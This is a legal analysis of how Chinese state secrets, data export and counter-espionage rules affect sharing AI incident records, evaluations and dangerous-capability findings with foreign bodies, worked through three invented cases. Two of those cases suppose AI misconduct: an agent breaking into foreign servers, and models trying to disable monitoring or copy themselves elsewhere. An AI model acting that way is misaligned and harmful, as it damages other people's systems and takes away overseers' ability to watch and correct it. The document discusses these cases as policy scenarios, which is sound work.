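# Chinese state secrets and data export law and the sharing of AI risk information abroad

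## What would be shared, with whom, and which Chinese laws apply

Several kinds of Chinese law control the sending of sensitive information abroad, and all of them can apply to information about the dangers of an AI system. The State Secrets Law protects matters that officials have classified. A group of data laws governs the export of personal information and of data that the government considers important to national security. Export controls cover technology and know-how, and other provisions bar companies from giving data or help to foreign authorities without official approval.

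The reach of China's state secrets and data export laws matters outside China because Chinese companies and institutes build and test advanced AI models, and a model that fails or is obtained by malicious users in one country can do damage in another. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Whether a Chinese developer or agency could lawfully share information through such a channel, or with a foreign government by any other route, depends on the information, the sender and the recipient.

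### Three kinds of AI risk information

AI risk information comes in three kinds. An incident record is the logs and reports of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including the test's methods and results. A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can carry out, or materially help with, a grave harm such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon.

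Incident records are mostly data about events, such as account names, network addresses, commands and messages. A lawyer will ask whether they contain personal information or details of a network that the state wants to protect. Evaluations contain know-how as well as results, and the know-how may count as technology under export controls. A dangerous-capability finding is sensitive because of its content. A one-line warning that a model can help design a pathogen includes no personal data and hardly any technology, but an official might well regard it as a matter of national security.

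Sensitivity also varies a good deal within each kind. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain why test methods are more sensitive than they look. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers use elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance. One such technique, the instruction to "think step by step", later went into the standing instructions of some commercial models. A rival who learns a good elicitation technique can therefore use it to make a model stronger, and a precise test of a dangerous skill gives anyone trying to build that skill a way to measure progress. Tests of cyber-offensive ability may also expose sensitive facts about real systems, which tests for biased or false output do not. The researchers consider common definitions of an AI incident much less risky to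 share, because these definitions mostly codify what all sides already know.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, turns such considerations into a sorting procedure. An AISI, or AI safety institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI models; the British one is now the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The paper examines what these two should share with an international network of similar institutes. It considers whether each item includes proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or help someone misuse them. If neither is true, the item is a "No Brainer" and is shared by default. Doubtful items fall into a "Gray Area" and are decided case by case. "High Trust" information stays out of the network, though an institute might still give it to a close ally.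 The table sets these tiers beside the question each item would raise in China.

| Item | Thurnherr's tier | Main question under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI incident; general standards for evaluation | No Brainers | Does it come from an unpublished government document? |
| Test results, shared after the model's release | Gray Area | Who commissioned the test, and has anyone classified the result? |
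| Detailed test methods, including elicitation | Gray Area | Is the method a controlled technology? |
| Test results, shared before release | High Trust | Does an unreleased model's dangerous ability count as a secret or as protected data? |
| Detailed report of a cyber incident at an AI company | High Trust | Do the logs contain personal or protected data, and did a foreign authority ask for them? |
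| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | High Trust | Does the transfer need an export licence? |

Thurnherr gives two main reasons for an institute to withhold information, and neither depends on any Chinese statute. Companies will stop cooperating with an institute that they see spreading their proprietary information, which does the most harm where the institute can't compel them. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, to a competing state or a malicious actor, who could learn from the results alone which lines of research are worth pursuing. Warnings about unreleased models, which a foreign government would most want, are in the most restricted tier even among friendly institutes. A Chinese company's silence about a dangerous test result is therefore weak evidence about Chinese law, because an American company might have kept quiet too.

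A sender can often lower the risk by sending less. Thurnherr would allow less detailed versions of cyber incident reports, and lists shared testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect platform, among the "No Brainers". A Chinese developer could in principle run its tests on such software and send abroad only a score and a sentence of explanation. The developer would then export little of the data and almost none of the know-how, but the question of whether the result is a state secret would remain.

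### Senders and recipients

A private developer, a state-backed laboratory and a ministry stand in different positions, but all must guard state secrets. The duty binds companies and citizens as well as officials, and it already did in the 2010 text of the law, which appears in English as Human Rights in China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010). Nigel Cory, a trade-policy consultant and a severe critic of Beijing's data policy, goes further in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), arguing that "political discretion rather than legal principle" separates a private company from an arm of the state in China. That probably overstates the case for everyday commerce, but it is more plausible for a finding about weapons or cyberattacks, where a company would expect officials to take an interest whatever its ownership.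 The government may already have some of this information, since developers of large language models must go through a security assessment with the internet regulator.

State-backed laboratories do much of the relevant testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the two governments' AI agencies, names the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among the institutions skilled in evaluation. Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing bodies with no testing programme of its own, though foreigners sometimes take it for China's AI safety institute. Such laboratories can publish work they do on their own account. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, issued a framework for managing frontier AI risks in July 2025, jointly with the consultancy Concordia AI. But when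 a laboratory works under a government contract, the ministry that paid for the results may have a say over them.

In China, the laboratory staff who understand a finding cannot decide to send it abroad, and the ministry officials who might decide usually lack the expertise to understand it and must rely on others to explain it. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington as well. China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in international talks on AI, but it cannot give orders to the regulators, the police or the army.

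Blocking rules apply most obviously to sharing information with a foreign regulator or police force. A foreign company, such as the owner of a hacked server, is not an authority, but the rules on data and technology exports still apply to sharing with it. Publishing the information avoids the question of which foreigners may receive it, but is the worst option if the information turns out to be secret.

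AI safety institutes are harder to classify. CAISI has no power to license or block a model, and companies give it access voluntarily, so it looks more like a technical laboratory than an enforcement agency. But it is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls against China. Since an executive order of June 2026, it has also worked with national security agencies on classified tests of cyber capabilities. A cautious Chinese lawyer therefore could not treat sharing information with CAISI as an ordinary scientific exchange.

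### How Chinese rules rank

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of authority among Chinese rules. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes; administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, makes to carry out laws or exercise its own powers; and departmental rules, which ministries and other central departments issue. Both a law and administrative regulations govern state secrecy. The legislature revised the State Secrets Law on 27 February 2024, with effect from 1 May, according to China Justice Observer's *China Revises State Secrets Protection Law*. The State Council followed with 74 articles of implementing regulations, in force from 1 September 2024.

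Ministry rules rank below laws, so a ministry cannot permit what a law forbids. Under Article 91, it also cannot add to the obligations of companies or citizens without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The laws on secrecy and data weaken this second limit because they are broad enough to provide a basis for many obligations. Article 102 gives the rules of different departments equal authority, each within its own field. Clearance from the data regulator therefore does not seem to settle whether the commerce ministry also requires an export licence.

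National standards fall outside this ranking, and many are formally only recommendations, but in practice they can determine the outcome of a case. The committee TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards in close coordination with the data regulator, and Cory describes its output as "binding and quasi-binding". Ministries use its March 2024 standard on classifying data, GB/T 43697-2024, as the reference for their own lists of important data.

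A company in doubt has few ways to get an authoritative answer. Article 48 reserves the interpretation of laws to the Standing Committee. Under Article 49, the State Council, the highest court, the chief prosecutor's office and a few other state bodies may request an interpretation, but private companies may not. The Standing Committee's staff may answer specific legal inquiries, but only interpretations the committee itself adopts have the force of law.

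### The laws and the agencies that apply them

Five bodies of law matter for AI risk information:

- The State Secrets Law protects state secrets, which are matters bearing on China's security and interests that officials have classified by legal procedure and that only certain people may know for a set time. It also covers work secrets: information from official duties that is not a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees the system.
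- The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law govern data exports. Important data, whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public safety, may leave China only after a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Core data form a still more strictly protected category.
- Blocking rules, spread over several laws, forbid giving data or help to foreign authorities without the Chinese government's approval. Which office must approve depends on the subject.
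- Technology export controls are the business of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which keeps the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export together with the science ministry.
- National security review is a separate power to examine, and stop, data handling, network purchases or investments that may affect national security. For data and networks the CAC's review office can open a case on its own initiative.

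AI companies deal with the CAC more often than with any other agency, since it regulates both AI services and data exports. It is also part of the Communist Party, formally listed under the party's Central Committee, and Cory points out that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a given decision reflects regulation or party direction. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets technical standards and identifies important data in industry and telecoms. The Ministry of Public Security polices networks and cybercrime, while the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and espionage. None of them specialises in judging the risks of advanced AI models.

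### Prohibition, permission and doubt

For a given item, sender and recipient, does the law forbid sharing, require permission, or leave so much doubt that people stay silent?

A prohibition leaves the sender no lawful way to share the information, while a permission requirement allows sharing once an official agrees. Whether permission is a practical option depends on who that official is, whether a procedure exists for this type of information, and how long approval takes. For example, a warning about a model due for release next week is of little use if approval takes two months.

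In deterrence by uncertainty, no rule clearly forbids the message, but nobody can confirm that it is allowed, and the sender faces the consequences of a wrong guess. According to Cory's testimony, the definition of important data is loose enough that regulators can apply the label after the fact, and the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 1 million yuan on individuals. An engineer who warns a foreign institute risks this kind of penalty personally, while the benefit goes to other people. Legal texts can show that sharing is prohibited or requires permission, but they can only show that deterrence is likely. Confirming that it happens requires evidence of how people behave, and even then their silence could come from commercial caution.

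### Three cases

Three invented cases make the question concrete.

In Case A, a private Chinese company tests a model before release and finds that it gives real help with cyberattacks or with making dangerous pathogens. No government body commissioned the test, and nobody has classified the result. The company wants to warn the UK AI Security Institute, which has not requested any information. The company could send only a warning, the scores, or the full test method with sample outputs, or it could give the institute access to the model.

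In Case B, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) running on a Chinese company's computers has broken into servers abroad. The logs that show how it got in are in China. They contain personal data, some of it about the agent's Chinese users and some copied from the foreign servers. The servers' owner wants the logs to repair the damage, and the cybercrime police in the owner's country want them for an investigation.

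In Case C, a state-backed laboratory tests several Chinese companies' models under a contract with a ministry. More than one model shows loss-of-control behaviour by trying to switch off monitoring or copy itself to other machines. The companies supplied their models for testing but did not agree to any disclosure abroad. The laboratory reports the results to the ministry, which considers telling the US government.

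## What the State Secrets Law covers and who decides

A state secret may not leave China without official approval, so in each of the three cases a lawyer would first ask whether the information is a state secret. That depends more on who produced the information and what officials have since done with it than on how dangerous it is.

### What makes something a state secret

Under Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, sensitive information is a state secret only if officials have determined its status by legal procedure. NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, compares the 2010 and 2024 texts in its chart *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, and the definition is identical in both. The 2024 text was probably still current in March 2026, when the Japanese trade agency JETRO last updated its translation, *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法, 2026).

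Article 13 covers major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, national security work and criminal investigations. It also covers any other matter that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (the secrecy administration) designates. Officials must classify a matter in these areas if a leak could harm the country's security or interests. The foreign affairs category includes anything China has promised other countries it will keep confidential. If the United States warned Beijing in confidence over the incident channel, that warning could become a Chinese state secret.

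A dangerous-capability finding could come under science and technology, which has special rules, or under national security. An incident record could come under criminal investigation once the police open a case. But the headings are circular, since each covers the "secret matters" in its field, and the detail is in separate lists for each sector. The secrecy administration writes these lists alone or with the central ministry concerned, except for the military ones, which the Central Military Commission writes. Under the secrecy administration's *Provisions on the Classification of State Secrets* (国家秘密定密管理规定, 2025), in force since 1 May 2025, each list has a main text and a catalogue. The catalogue gives each item's name, secrecy level and term, who may know it, and which tier of government produces it.

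Outsiders can't always read these lists, because the law requires publication only "within the relevant scope" and a list may itself be secret. One public example is the *Provisions on the Scope of State Secrets in Mapping* (测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定, 2020), issued by the natural resources ministry and the secrecy administration. Its main text sorts secrets by the harm a leak would do. The lowest level includes secrets whose leak would harm the country's core mapping technology, intellectual property protection or social stability. Similar wording in a list for AI would cover many model evaluations.

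The expected harm also determines the level:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Longest normal term | Who may classify a new matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and organisations they authorise |
| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and organisations they authorise |
| Confidential (秘密) | Some harm | 10 years | The same as for "secret" |

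A sector list can set a different term, and the body that classified a matter can extend its term before it runs out.

### Who may classify

The law gives the power to classify information to "organs and units", meaning state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets. A laboratory with defence contracts is such a unit. A private developer that does no secret work seems to fall outside the term, so it would have no power to classify information, though it must still protect any state secret it learns.

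Within a ministry or laboratory, the employee who handles a matter proposes its secrecy level, its term and the people who may know it. The head of the organisation, or someone the head designates, then approves the proposal. The State Council's *Regulations for Implementing the Law on Guarding State Secrets* (中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例, 2024) require these steps, along with protective measures, when the secret arises. Under the 2025 provisions, the organisation must also keep a written record of the legal basis and mark the document.

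A ministry can also authorise other organisations to classify information. An organisation may qualify if it regularly produces secrets in the ministry's field, which the 2025 provisions define as an average of at least six new secrets a year over three years. One that does classified work on the ministry's behalf may also be authorised, for specified matters. The authorisation must be in writing, normally lasts no more than five years, and cannot be passed on. A state-backed laboratory that tests models for a ministry could receive this power, though the ministry is not obliged to grant it.

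An organisation does not need classification authority to classify a document it derives from someone else's secret. If the document repeats, summarises, edits or elaborates on the secret, the organisation must carry over the classification. A one-page summary of a classified evaluation is therefore normally classified too. This limits how far a laboratory can reduce sensitivity by sending less information, as Thurnherr recommends for cyber incident reports. The exception is a report in which the classifier has marked the "secret points", the passages that need protection. A laboratory could then argue that it may send abroad a score or general warning that falls outside those passages.

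The 2025 provisions bar officials from classifying matters that the public needs to know widely, matters that the law requires to be public, and anything already lawfully public or so widely known that nobody can control who learns it. They also exclude work secrets, trade secrets and personal privacy. A developer who argues that its unpublished test results are trade secrets, and so cannot be state secrets, might not succeed, because a result that matches an item on a sector list could plausibly be both, and the provisions don't specify which status would take precedence.

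### Doubtful matters and aggregated data

New kinds of information often fit the law's general description without appearing on any list, and AI risk information is a likely example. Under the State Council's regulations, an organisation with such information assigns it a provisional level, protects it at that level, and reports it within ten working days. If the proposed level is top secret or the report comes from a central state body, the national secrecy administration has another ten working days to decide. Otherwise, the provincial secrecy department decides within the same period. An organisation that disagrees with an existing classification can raise an objection with the original classifier and then appeal to the secrecy authorities. Until the dispute is settled, everyone must apply the highest level that any side has proposed.

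Four weeks is fast for a bureaucracy but too slow for an urgent warning. Private companies face a bigger difficulty, because only organs and units can use the procedure. A company outside that group can ask the provincial office for advice, but neither the law nor the regulations require the office to reply, and an informal answer may not protect the company later.

Article 36, which has no counterpart in the 2010 text, requires organs and units to protect data that become a state secret when aggregated or linked. According to the 2025 provisions, this can happen when the combined data reach "a certain precision or scale". If the combined data meet the law's general test but no list covers them, the organ or unit must first protect them and then ask the central body in charge of the sector for a decision.

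The rule fits comparative testing fairly well. A foreign government would learn little from one failed test of one chatbot, but a table of many Chinese models' failures, with the prompts that produced them, would show where the country's AI industry is vulnerable. No article specifies how many results separate the first case from the second.

### What changed between 2010 and 2024

The subjects, levels and maximum terms are also the same in both texts. The changes lie mostly in administration:

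| Matter | 2010 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Sector lists | The secrecy administration writes them with the foreign affairs, police, state security and other central bodies | It may also write them alone; they must be "necessary" and "reasonable" |
| Power to authorise classifiers | Central, provincial and city-level bodies | National and provincial secrecy departments as well, in special cases |
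| Review of existing secrets | At regular intervals | Every year |
| Aggregated data | No rule | Organs and units must protect data that become secret in combination |
| Secrets for foreign parties | A competent central or provincial department approves | The sender follows "relevant state provisions" |
| Work secrets | No rule | Organs and units must protect them |

The 2024 text also adds an article on the Communist Party's leadership of secrecy work. Officials gave technical reasons for the accompanying regulations, saying that the risks of leaks and theft have become more varied and harder to see as secrets move onto networks, according to China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024). In *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, the commentator Geotechnopolit considers most of the revision an update or a clarification, and cites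 the requirement that sector lists be necessary and reasonable, and the marking of secret points, as signs of a wish for precision. That is a fair description of the rules on classifying, but it fits the article on foreign parties less well, because the 2010 version specified which departments could approve a disclosure and the 2024 version doesn't.

### Work secrets

Article 64 requires organs and units to protect their work secrets, whether they produced the information or obtained it from others. The only harm required is that a leak would have "certain adverse effects". Critics abroad saw this as a broad extension of the law. Geotechnopolit replies that the concept is old and mainly concerns officials. China's Civil Servant Law of 2005 already told civil servants to keep work secrets, and the United States has a comparable category, "Controlled Unclassified Information". Geotechnopolit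 attributes the vague wording to a Chinese habit of passing general laws and leaving the detail to later rules, but concedes that it adds ambiguity and that foreign companies have reason to worry.

The text mostly supports the narrower reading. The duty applies to organs and units. The only penalty that the State Council's regulations set for a leak is disciplinary action against the people directly responsible, and only in serious cases. A private company's own test results do not become work secrets when it sends a copy to a regulator. The regulator's staff must protect their copy, but Article 64 does not stop the company from using the original.

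The critics have a better case on the breadth of the work secrets category. The October 2023 draft would have limited it to information whose leak would obstruct an organisation's work or damage national security or the public interest, but the final text uses looser wording. Central state bodies write the lists of work secrets for their own sectors and file them with the secrecy administration, but they do not have to publish them. The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law also sets a precedent for extending the duty of secrecy to the public, because it requires companies and individuals to protect any work secrets about counter-espionage that they know.

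Article 64 also provides for separate measures for managing work secrets. No national measures appear to be public, though the government may have issued them internally. Henan province's *Measures for Guarding State Secrets* (河南省保守国家秘密管理办法, 2025), in force since February 2026, direct organisations to follow "relevant state provisions" on work secrets without naming any. Declassification in Henan also does not by itself allow publication. If a declassified state secret meets the conditions for a work secret, the organisation must turn it into one, and nobody may then publish it without the original classifier's consent.

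### Giving a state secret to a foreign party

A state secret can lawfully go abroad. Article 37 of the law covers disclosure to foreign organisations, including those set up in China, but leaves the procedure to other rules. Put together, the State Council's regulations and the 2025 provisions suggest this sequence:

1. The Chinese organisation identifies who classified the matter. If another body did, it asks that body for consent, which the 2025 provisions require before a secret goes to anyone outside the organisations entitled to know it.
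2. It finds the secrecy provisions for its field and seeks whatever approval they demand.
3. It carries out a review and assessment of the disclosure.
4. It signs a confidentiality agreement with the recipient and checks that the recipient keeps to it.
5. It obtains separate permission to take documents or storage devices out of the country. Nobody may post them abroad, top-secret ones may not leave unless special state provisions allow it, and electronic transmission needs approved protection.

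The second step is unclear because the regulations name no approving office for AI and set no deadline. Mapping again provides an example of a complete procedure. Under the *Measures for Providing Classified Mapping Results to Foreign Parties* (对外提供涉密测绘成果管理办法), the Chinese partner applies to the Ministry of Natural Resources if a central body approved the joint project, and to the provincial department if a lower government did. The applicant must show that the project needs the data and that their type, quantity and precision match the purpose. The approving office must consult the military before it decides.

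This procedure is meant for a planned project with a known partner, so it is a poor model for an urgent warning. The confidentiality agreement could also be awkward, because an institute such as CAISI, which tests models with national security agencies, might not be able to promise to keep a Chinese finding from those agencies.

The agency that classified a matter, or its superior, has the simpler option of declassifying it early if disclosure would no longer harm national security and interests. When an agency decides that its work requires publishing something it had kept secret while making its own decisions, formal publication counts as declassification. The State Secrets Law therefore leaves the government free to warn foreigners about AI.

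### Supplying secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners

Sending a state secret abroad without approval can count as a leak even if no unauthorized person reads it. Under the secrecy administration's *Measures for Handling Leak Cases* (泄密案件查处办法), in force since 2018, a secret has leaked if it passes beyond the people allowed to know it and nobody can prove that it did not reach anyone unauthorized. The Measures treat unprotected transmission over the internet in the same way. An engineer who emailed a classified finding to a foreign colleague could not avoid liability by showing that the colleague had deleted it unread.

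Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" for foreigners. A judicial interpretation, partially translated by a US government commission in CECC's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*, defines intelligence as items that involve the nation's security and interests and either are not public or, under regulations, should not become public. No official has to classify such an item beforehand. A work secret that touches on national security could fit the definition, and so could a private company's unpublished test of a model's skill at cyberattacks.

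The word "illegally" should narrow the offence, since most unpublished information that companies send abroad is sent legally. But the two articles that the commission translated do not explain what makes supplying unclassified information illegal. If the offence requires a breach of another rule, such as the data export laws, a company that complied with those rules would be fairly safe, but compliance would not protect it if sensitive content alone is enough to make the supply illegal.

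The *Counter-Espionage Law* (中华人民共和国反间谍法, 2023) is broader still, because Article 4 adds "other documents, data, materials and items" related to national security and interests to secrets and intelligence. It applies when any foreign organisation or person, not only a spy agency, steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides such material, or when a Chinese organisation or person does so in collusion with one. The State Council's *Implementing Rules for the Counter-Espionage Law* (中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则, 2017), which predate the revision, extend the term "foreign organisation" to branches inside China. A foreign AI safety institute would plainly count as a foreign organisation. An unsolicited warning to one would be harder to describe as collusion than a series of reports that the institute had requested or paid for.

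The law does not define "national security and interests" in enough detail for a company to check its own documents. CISTEC's *Recent Developments Concerning China's "National Security"* (最近の中国の「国家安全」関連動向について, 2025), a briefing from a Japanese body that advises exporters, suggests using the examples of important data in a recommended national standard as a guide. It also mentions a Japanese woman who was sentenced to six years for spying over material that was not a state secret. Her case shows that the lack of a classification mark is not a complete defence, although a single case can't show how often this happens.

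### Can officials make anything secret afterwards?

The State Secrets Law and its regulations give some protection against the fear that Beijing can declare any information a state secret once it has reached foreigners, which resembles Cory's complaint that regulators can apply the label "important data" after the fact. Article 2 makes legal procedure part of the definition of a state secret, the regulations require classification when the secret arises, and officials may not classify what is already lawfully public. If an organisation classifies something it shouldn't and the consequences are serious, it must discipline those responsible. This last safeguard is probably weak, because the same article also punishes failure to classify, and a leak is much easier to trace to an official than the harm from a warning that nobody sent.

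Other provisions do allow a decision about secrecy after the event. When investigators suspect a leak, Article 53 lets them ask the national or provincial secrecy department whether the matter was a secret and at what level. The department has 30 days to answer, not counting time spent consulting experts, and its head can extend this by another 30. It must base its opinion on the secrecy laws and the sector lists, among other things, but nothing limits it to documents already marked. The judicial interpretation also allows someone who supplies an unmarked item to a foreigner to be prosecuted under Article 111 if they knew, or should have known, that it relates to the nation's security and interests.

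The fear is therefore exaggerated for state secrets. An investigator could probably treat an unmarked document as secret if it matched an item on a list, even if the sender had never seen the list. Treating a document as secret would be much harder to reconcile with Article 2 if no list covered the information and no organisation had begun to classify it. This may make little difference to the sender, however, because information can be "intelligence" without being classified, and the same secrecy departments give opinions on whether it is.

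### The three cases under the secrecy rules

In Case A, the private company's finding is not a state secret on the facts given, because nobody has classified it and the company has no power to do so. The State Secrets Law neither prohibits the warning to the UK AI Security Institute nor requires permission for it. The legal risk comes from the intelligence offence, and any useful warning would increase it, because telling the institute that a model gives real help with making pathogens is evidence that the company knew the subject concerned national security. Sending only the warning or the scores would disclose less than sending the full method with sample outputs, but any of these would be unpublished information on the same sensitive subject.

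The company would be prudent to consult its regulator first, although this could prevent it from sharing its finding abroad without approval. The regulator can classify its own assessment, and if the finding fits a sector list, it may tell the company to treat the finding as secret too. The company would then need approval to share it. If the company had already lawfully published a general warning, the provisions on public information would protect the warning but not the unpublished details behind it.

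Secrecy law is a smaller obstacle in Case B. Logs of a break-in at a foreign firm are not normally state secrets, and the servers' owner already knows part of what they contain. But if the Chinese police opened an investigation, their file could be secret, and the company might have to treat copies of its logs as part of it. And if one of the agent's users was an official who had given it classified papers, the logs would contain state secrets. The company, as a network operator, would then have to take remedial measures and report the leak to the authorities. Otherwise, the company's lawyers would worry more about personal data and the foreign police request.

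The secrecy rules restrict Case C the most. A ministry that commissions classified work must set the work's classification level and sign a confidentiality agreement with the laboratory, so the laboratory would know from the start that it could not disclose the results. Even under an unclassified contract, the ministry could classify the report on receiving it, and the combined record of several companies' failures would be a natural candidate for the rule on aggregated data. If the ministry neither commissioned the work as classified nor classified the report, the results would probably still be work secrets. In all these situations, the laboratory could not safely tell the US government anything on its own initiative.

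The ministry has more freedom. If it classified the results itself, it can declassify a short warning or begin the procedure for foreign disclosure. If the report contains another body's secrets, the ministry also needs that body's consent. Disclosure in Case C therefore requires permission, but the law doesn't set a deadline for the ministry to decide or require it to tell anyone abroad.

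## When a scientific or technical finding is classified

Science and technology have their own secrecy rules, the *Provisions on Scientific and Technological Secrecy* (科学技术保密规定, 2015), whose tests are more specific than those in the State Secrets Law. The science ministry and the secrecy administration issued the Provisions to replace rules from 1995 and do not seem to have revised them since. Article 106 of the Science and Technology Progress Law gives the Provisions a second basis in statute. It requires the state to protect scientific secrets that bear on its security and interests, according to the translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET.

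### The tests and the exclusions

Under Article 9 of the provisions, officials must classify a scientific or technical matter if a leak could do any of the following:

- weaken the country's defence or its ability to keep public order;
- make its science and technology less competitive internationally;
- hold back long-term economic and social development;
- damage its reputation, its rights and interests, or its foreign relations.

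Like the general rules, Article 11 excludes anything that is already public in China or abroad, or too widespread to control. It also excludes traditional crafts and matters with no international competitive value and no bearing on defence or public order.

Officials have limited discretion in applying these tests. The secrecy administration and the science ministry write a separate list of scientific secrets, and the 2025 provisions on classification require an organisation to use exactly the level given in the list's catalogue. A finding that meets a test but appears on no list goes through the procedure for doubtful matters. As with other secrets, the level depends on the expected harm, but the science provisions add a presumption against "top secret".

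### Who proposes and who approves

An organisation with classification authority decides for itself whether to classify a finding. An organisation without that authority must protect the finding and refer it to its superior body or, if it has none, to the ministry for its industry. If it has neither, it applies to the provincial science department. Individuals also apply to that department, but only after evaluation and testing have shown their result to be "mature and reliable". This requirement would rule out most early signs of danger in a model.

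For technology that needs official approval to enter the market, the request goes to the central department that grants the approval. For a language model, that might be the CAC, since it assesses such models before release, but the provisions predate that system and do not define market approval.

Article 17 directs organisations to classify when they draft research plans and programmes, approve a project, evaluate its results and formally accept the finished work. These are mostly steps in state-managed research. A company that tests its own model before release may go through none of them.

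The classifier must also record the secret's "key points" (保密要点), the core information that needs protection. These points can include technical know-how, parameters, data from sensitive fields and the secret uses of a result. An evaluation's elicitation techniques and sample outputs would fit this description well, and much better than a one-sentence warning would.

### Papers, travel and joint research

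Nobody may disclose scientific secrets in published papers, online posts, or open lectures, visits and joint research. Researchers with access to such secrets need a secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or take part in an academic exchange, and they must tell their employer's secrecy office before any scientific or business contact with foreigners. Under the State Secrets Law, as reproduced by NPC Observer, they also need approval to travel abroad, and they face limits on travel and new employment for a period after leaving the job. A researcher who knows a classified test result would therefore need permission to attend an AI safety meeting abroad, even to talk about something else.

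Classified projects have the tightest rules. The commissioning body, the laboratory, the project leader and the researchers sign a chain of secrecy undertakings, and the laboratory should not normally hire foreigners. Students may work on such projects, but under the *Measures for Classified Postgraduates and Dissertations* (涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法, 2016) they generally handle only the lowest level of secrets.

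A scientific secret can still go abroad with approval. Article 32 of the science provisions, presumably one of the "relevant state provisions" to which the State Secrets Law refers, names the approving offices that the general rules leave out:

| Level | Who approves disclosure abroad |
|---|---|
| Confidential | The competent central ministry or provincial department |
| Secret | The competent central ministry |
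| Top secret | Normally nobody; if disclosure is truly necessary, the competent ministry consents and the science ministry approves |

After approving a disclosure, the department has ten working days to notify the science authorities, but the provisions set no deadline for the approval itself.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

A company decides what to treat as a trade secret and may share it with anyone it trusts, but if the information is a state secret, officials decide who may know it. Trade secrecy also has a different purpose from state secrecy. The 2010 rules for companies owned by the central government grade trade secrets by how much a leak would harm the company's economic interests. WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, has published a translation of these rules.

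If a test method qualifies as both a state secret and a trade secret, the 2010 rules require these state-owned companies to protect it as a state secret. If the scope of state secrets later widens to cover a company's trade secrets, the company must have them classified by legal procedure. The rules do not bind private companies, but the outcome would probably be the same for them, since a company's commercial interest in a method does not let it override a classification. China also issued new trade secret rules in 2026, but China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* describes them as a modernisation of enforcement and not a major legal reform.

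### When a private AI company comes under the rules

The science provisions apply to state bodies, to individuals and to organisations "involved with" state scientific secrets. A private company may not know whether they apply to it until somebody decides whether its finding is a state secret.

A classified contract makes clear whether a finding is secret. Some companies also need a secrecy qualification, a licence that officials grant after a review. Article 41 of the State Secrets Law requires one for businesses that integrate classified information systems, develop or produce weapons, build classified military facilities, or make and repair the media on which secrets are stored. An AI company that installs its model on a classified government network would probably need the qualification. Testing a commercial chatbot would not require it, and holding one does not make all of a company's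 research secret. But if the company reused a classified test method on its commercial model, its report could also be classified.

Government funding can restrict the sharing of findings even when a project is not secret, though less than classification does. The Science and Technology Progress Law requires those who carry out government-funded projects to submit reports, and requires approval from the project's managers before intellectual property from the project is transferred or exclusively licensed to a foreign party. The science ministry's standard on *Codes and Marking for the Secrecy Levels of Scientific Reports* (科技报告保密等级代码与标识) has a "restricted" grade between open reports and state secrets. It applies to reports that contain know-how or sensitive information, and limits their circulation for a time. A funding ministry could therefore keep an evaluation from foreign readers without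 classifying it as a state secret.

The General Office of the State Council's *Measures for the Management of Scientific Data* (2018) make government-funded research data open by default, with broad exceptions that include data related to national security, the public interest and trade secrets. Before sharing such data with anyone outside, the holder must review the purpose, the recipient's qualifications and the secrecy conditions. Researchers publishing in a foreign journal that asks for the underlying data must first submit the data to their own institution.

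These measures mostly do not apply to privately funded data, which here include data funded by state-owned companies. Article 15 makes an exception for data involving state secrets, national security and the public interest, which the holder must submit under "relevant regulations" that the article does not identify. Submitting the data would not in itself stop a company from warning a foreign institute, but officials would see the data and might then classify them.

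### Does a dangerous-capability finding fit the tests?

Public Chinese legal writing on this question is scarce. Most of what exists on AI and secrecy treats AI as a way for secrets to leak or as a tool for catching leaks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who edit a journal at China's Air Force Engineering University, worry that AI can efficiently extract secrets from published papers, and want editors to screen manuscripts with better software. *Enhancing Aerospace Classified Information Security through Large-scale Models* describes a language-model system for secrecy review that caught 96% of the classified material in its tests. Neither addresses whether the result of an AI safety test should itself be secret.

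The scope of secrecy is broad in official rhetoric. Ren Kai (2026), in an article for National Security Education Day, writes that secrecy work must extend wherever national security does. Chinese officials and scholars increasingly discuss AI as a security matter, so this principle could cover much AI research, but it is a slogan and cannot replace the tests in Article 9.

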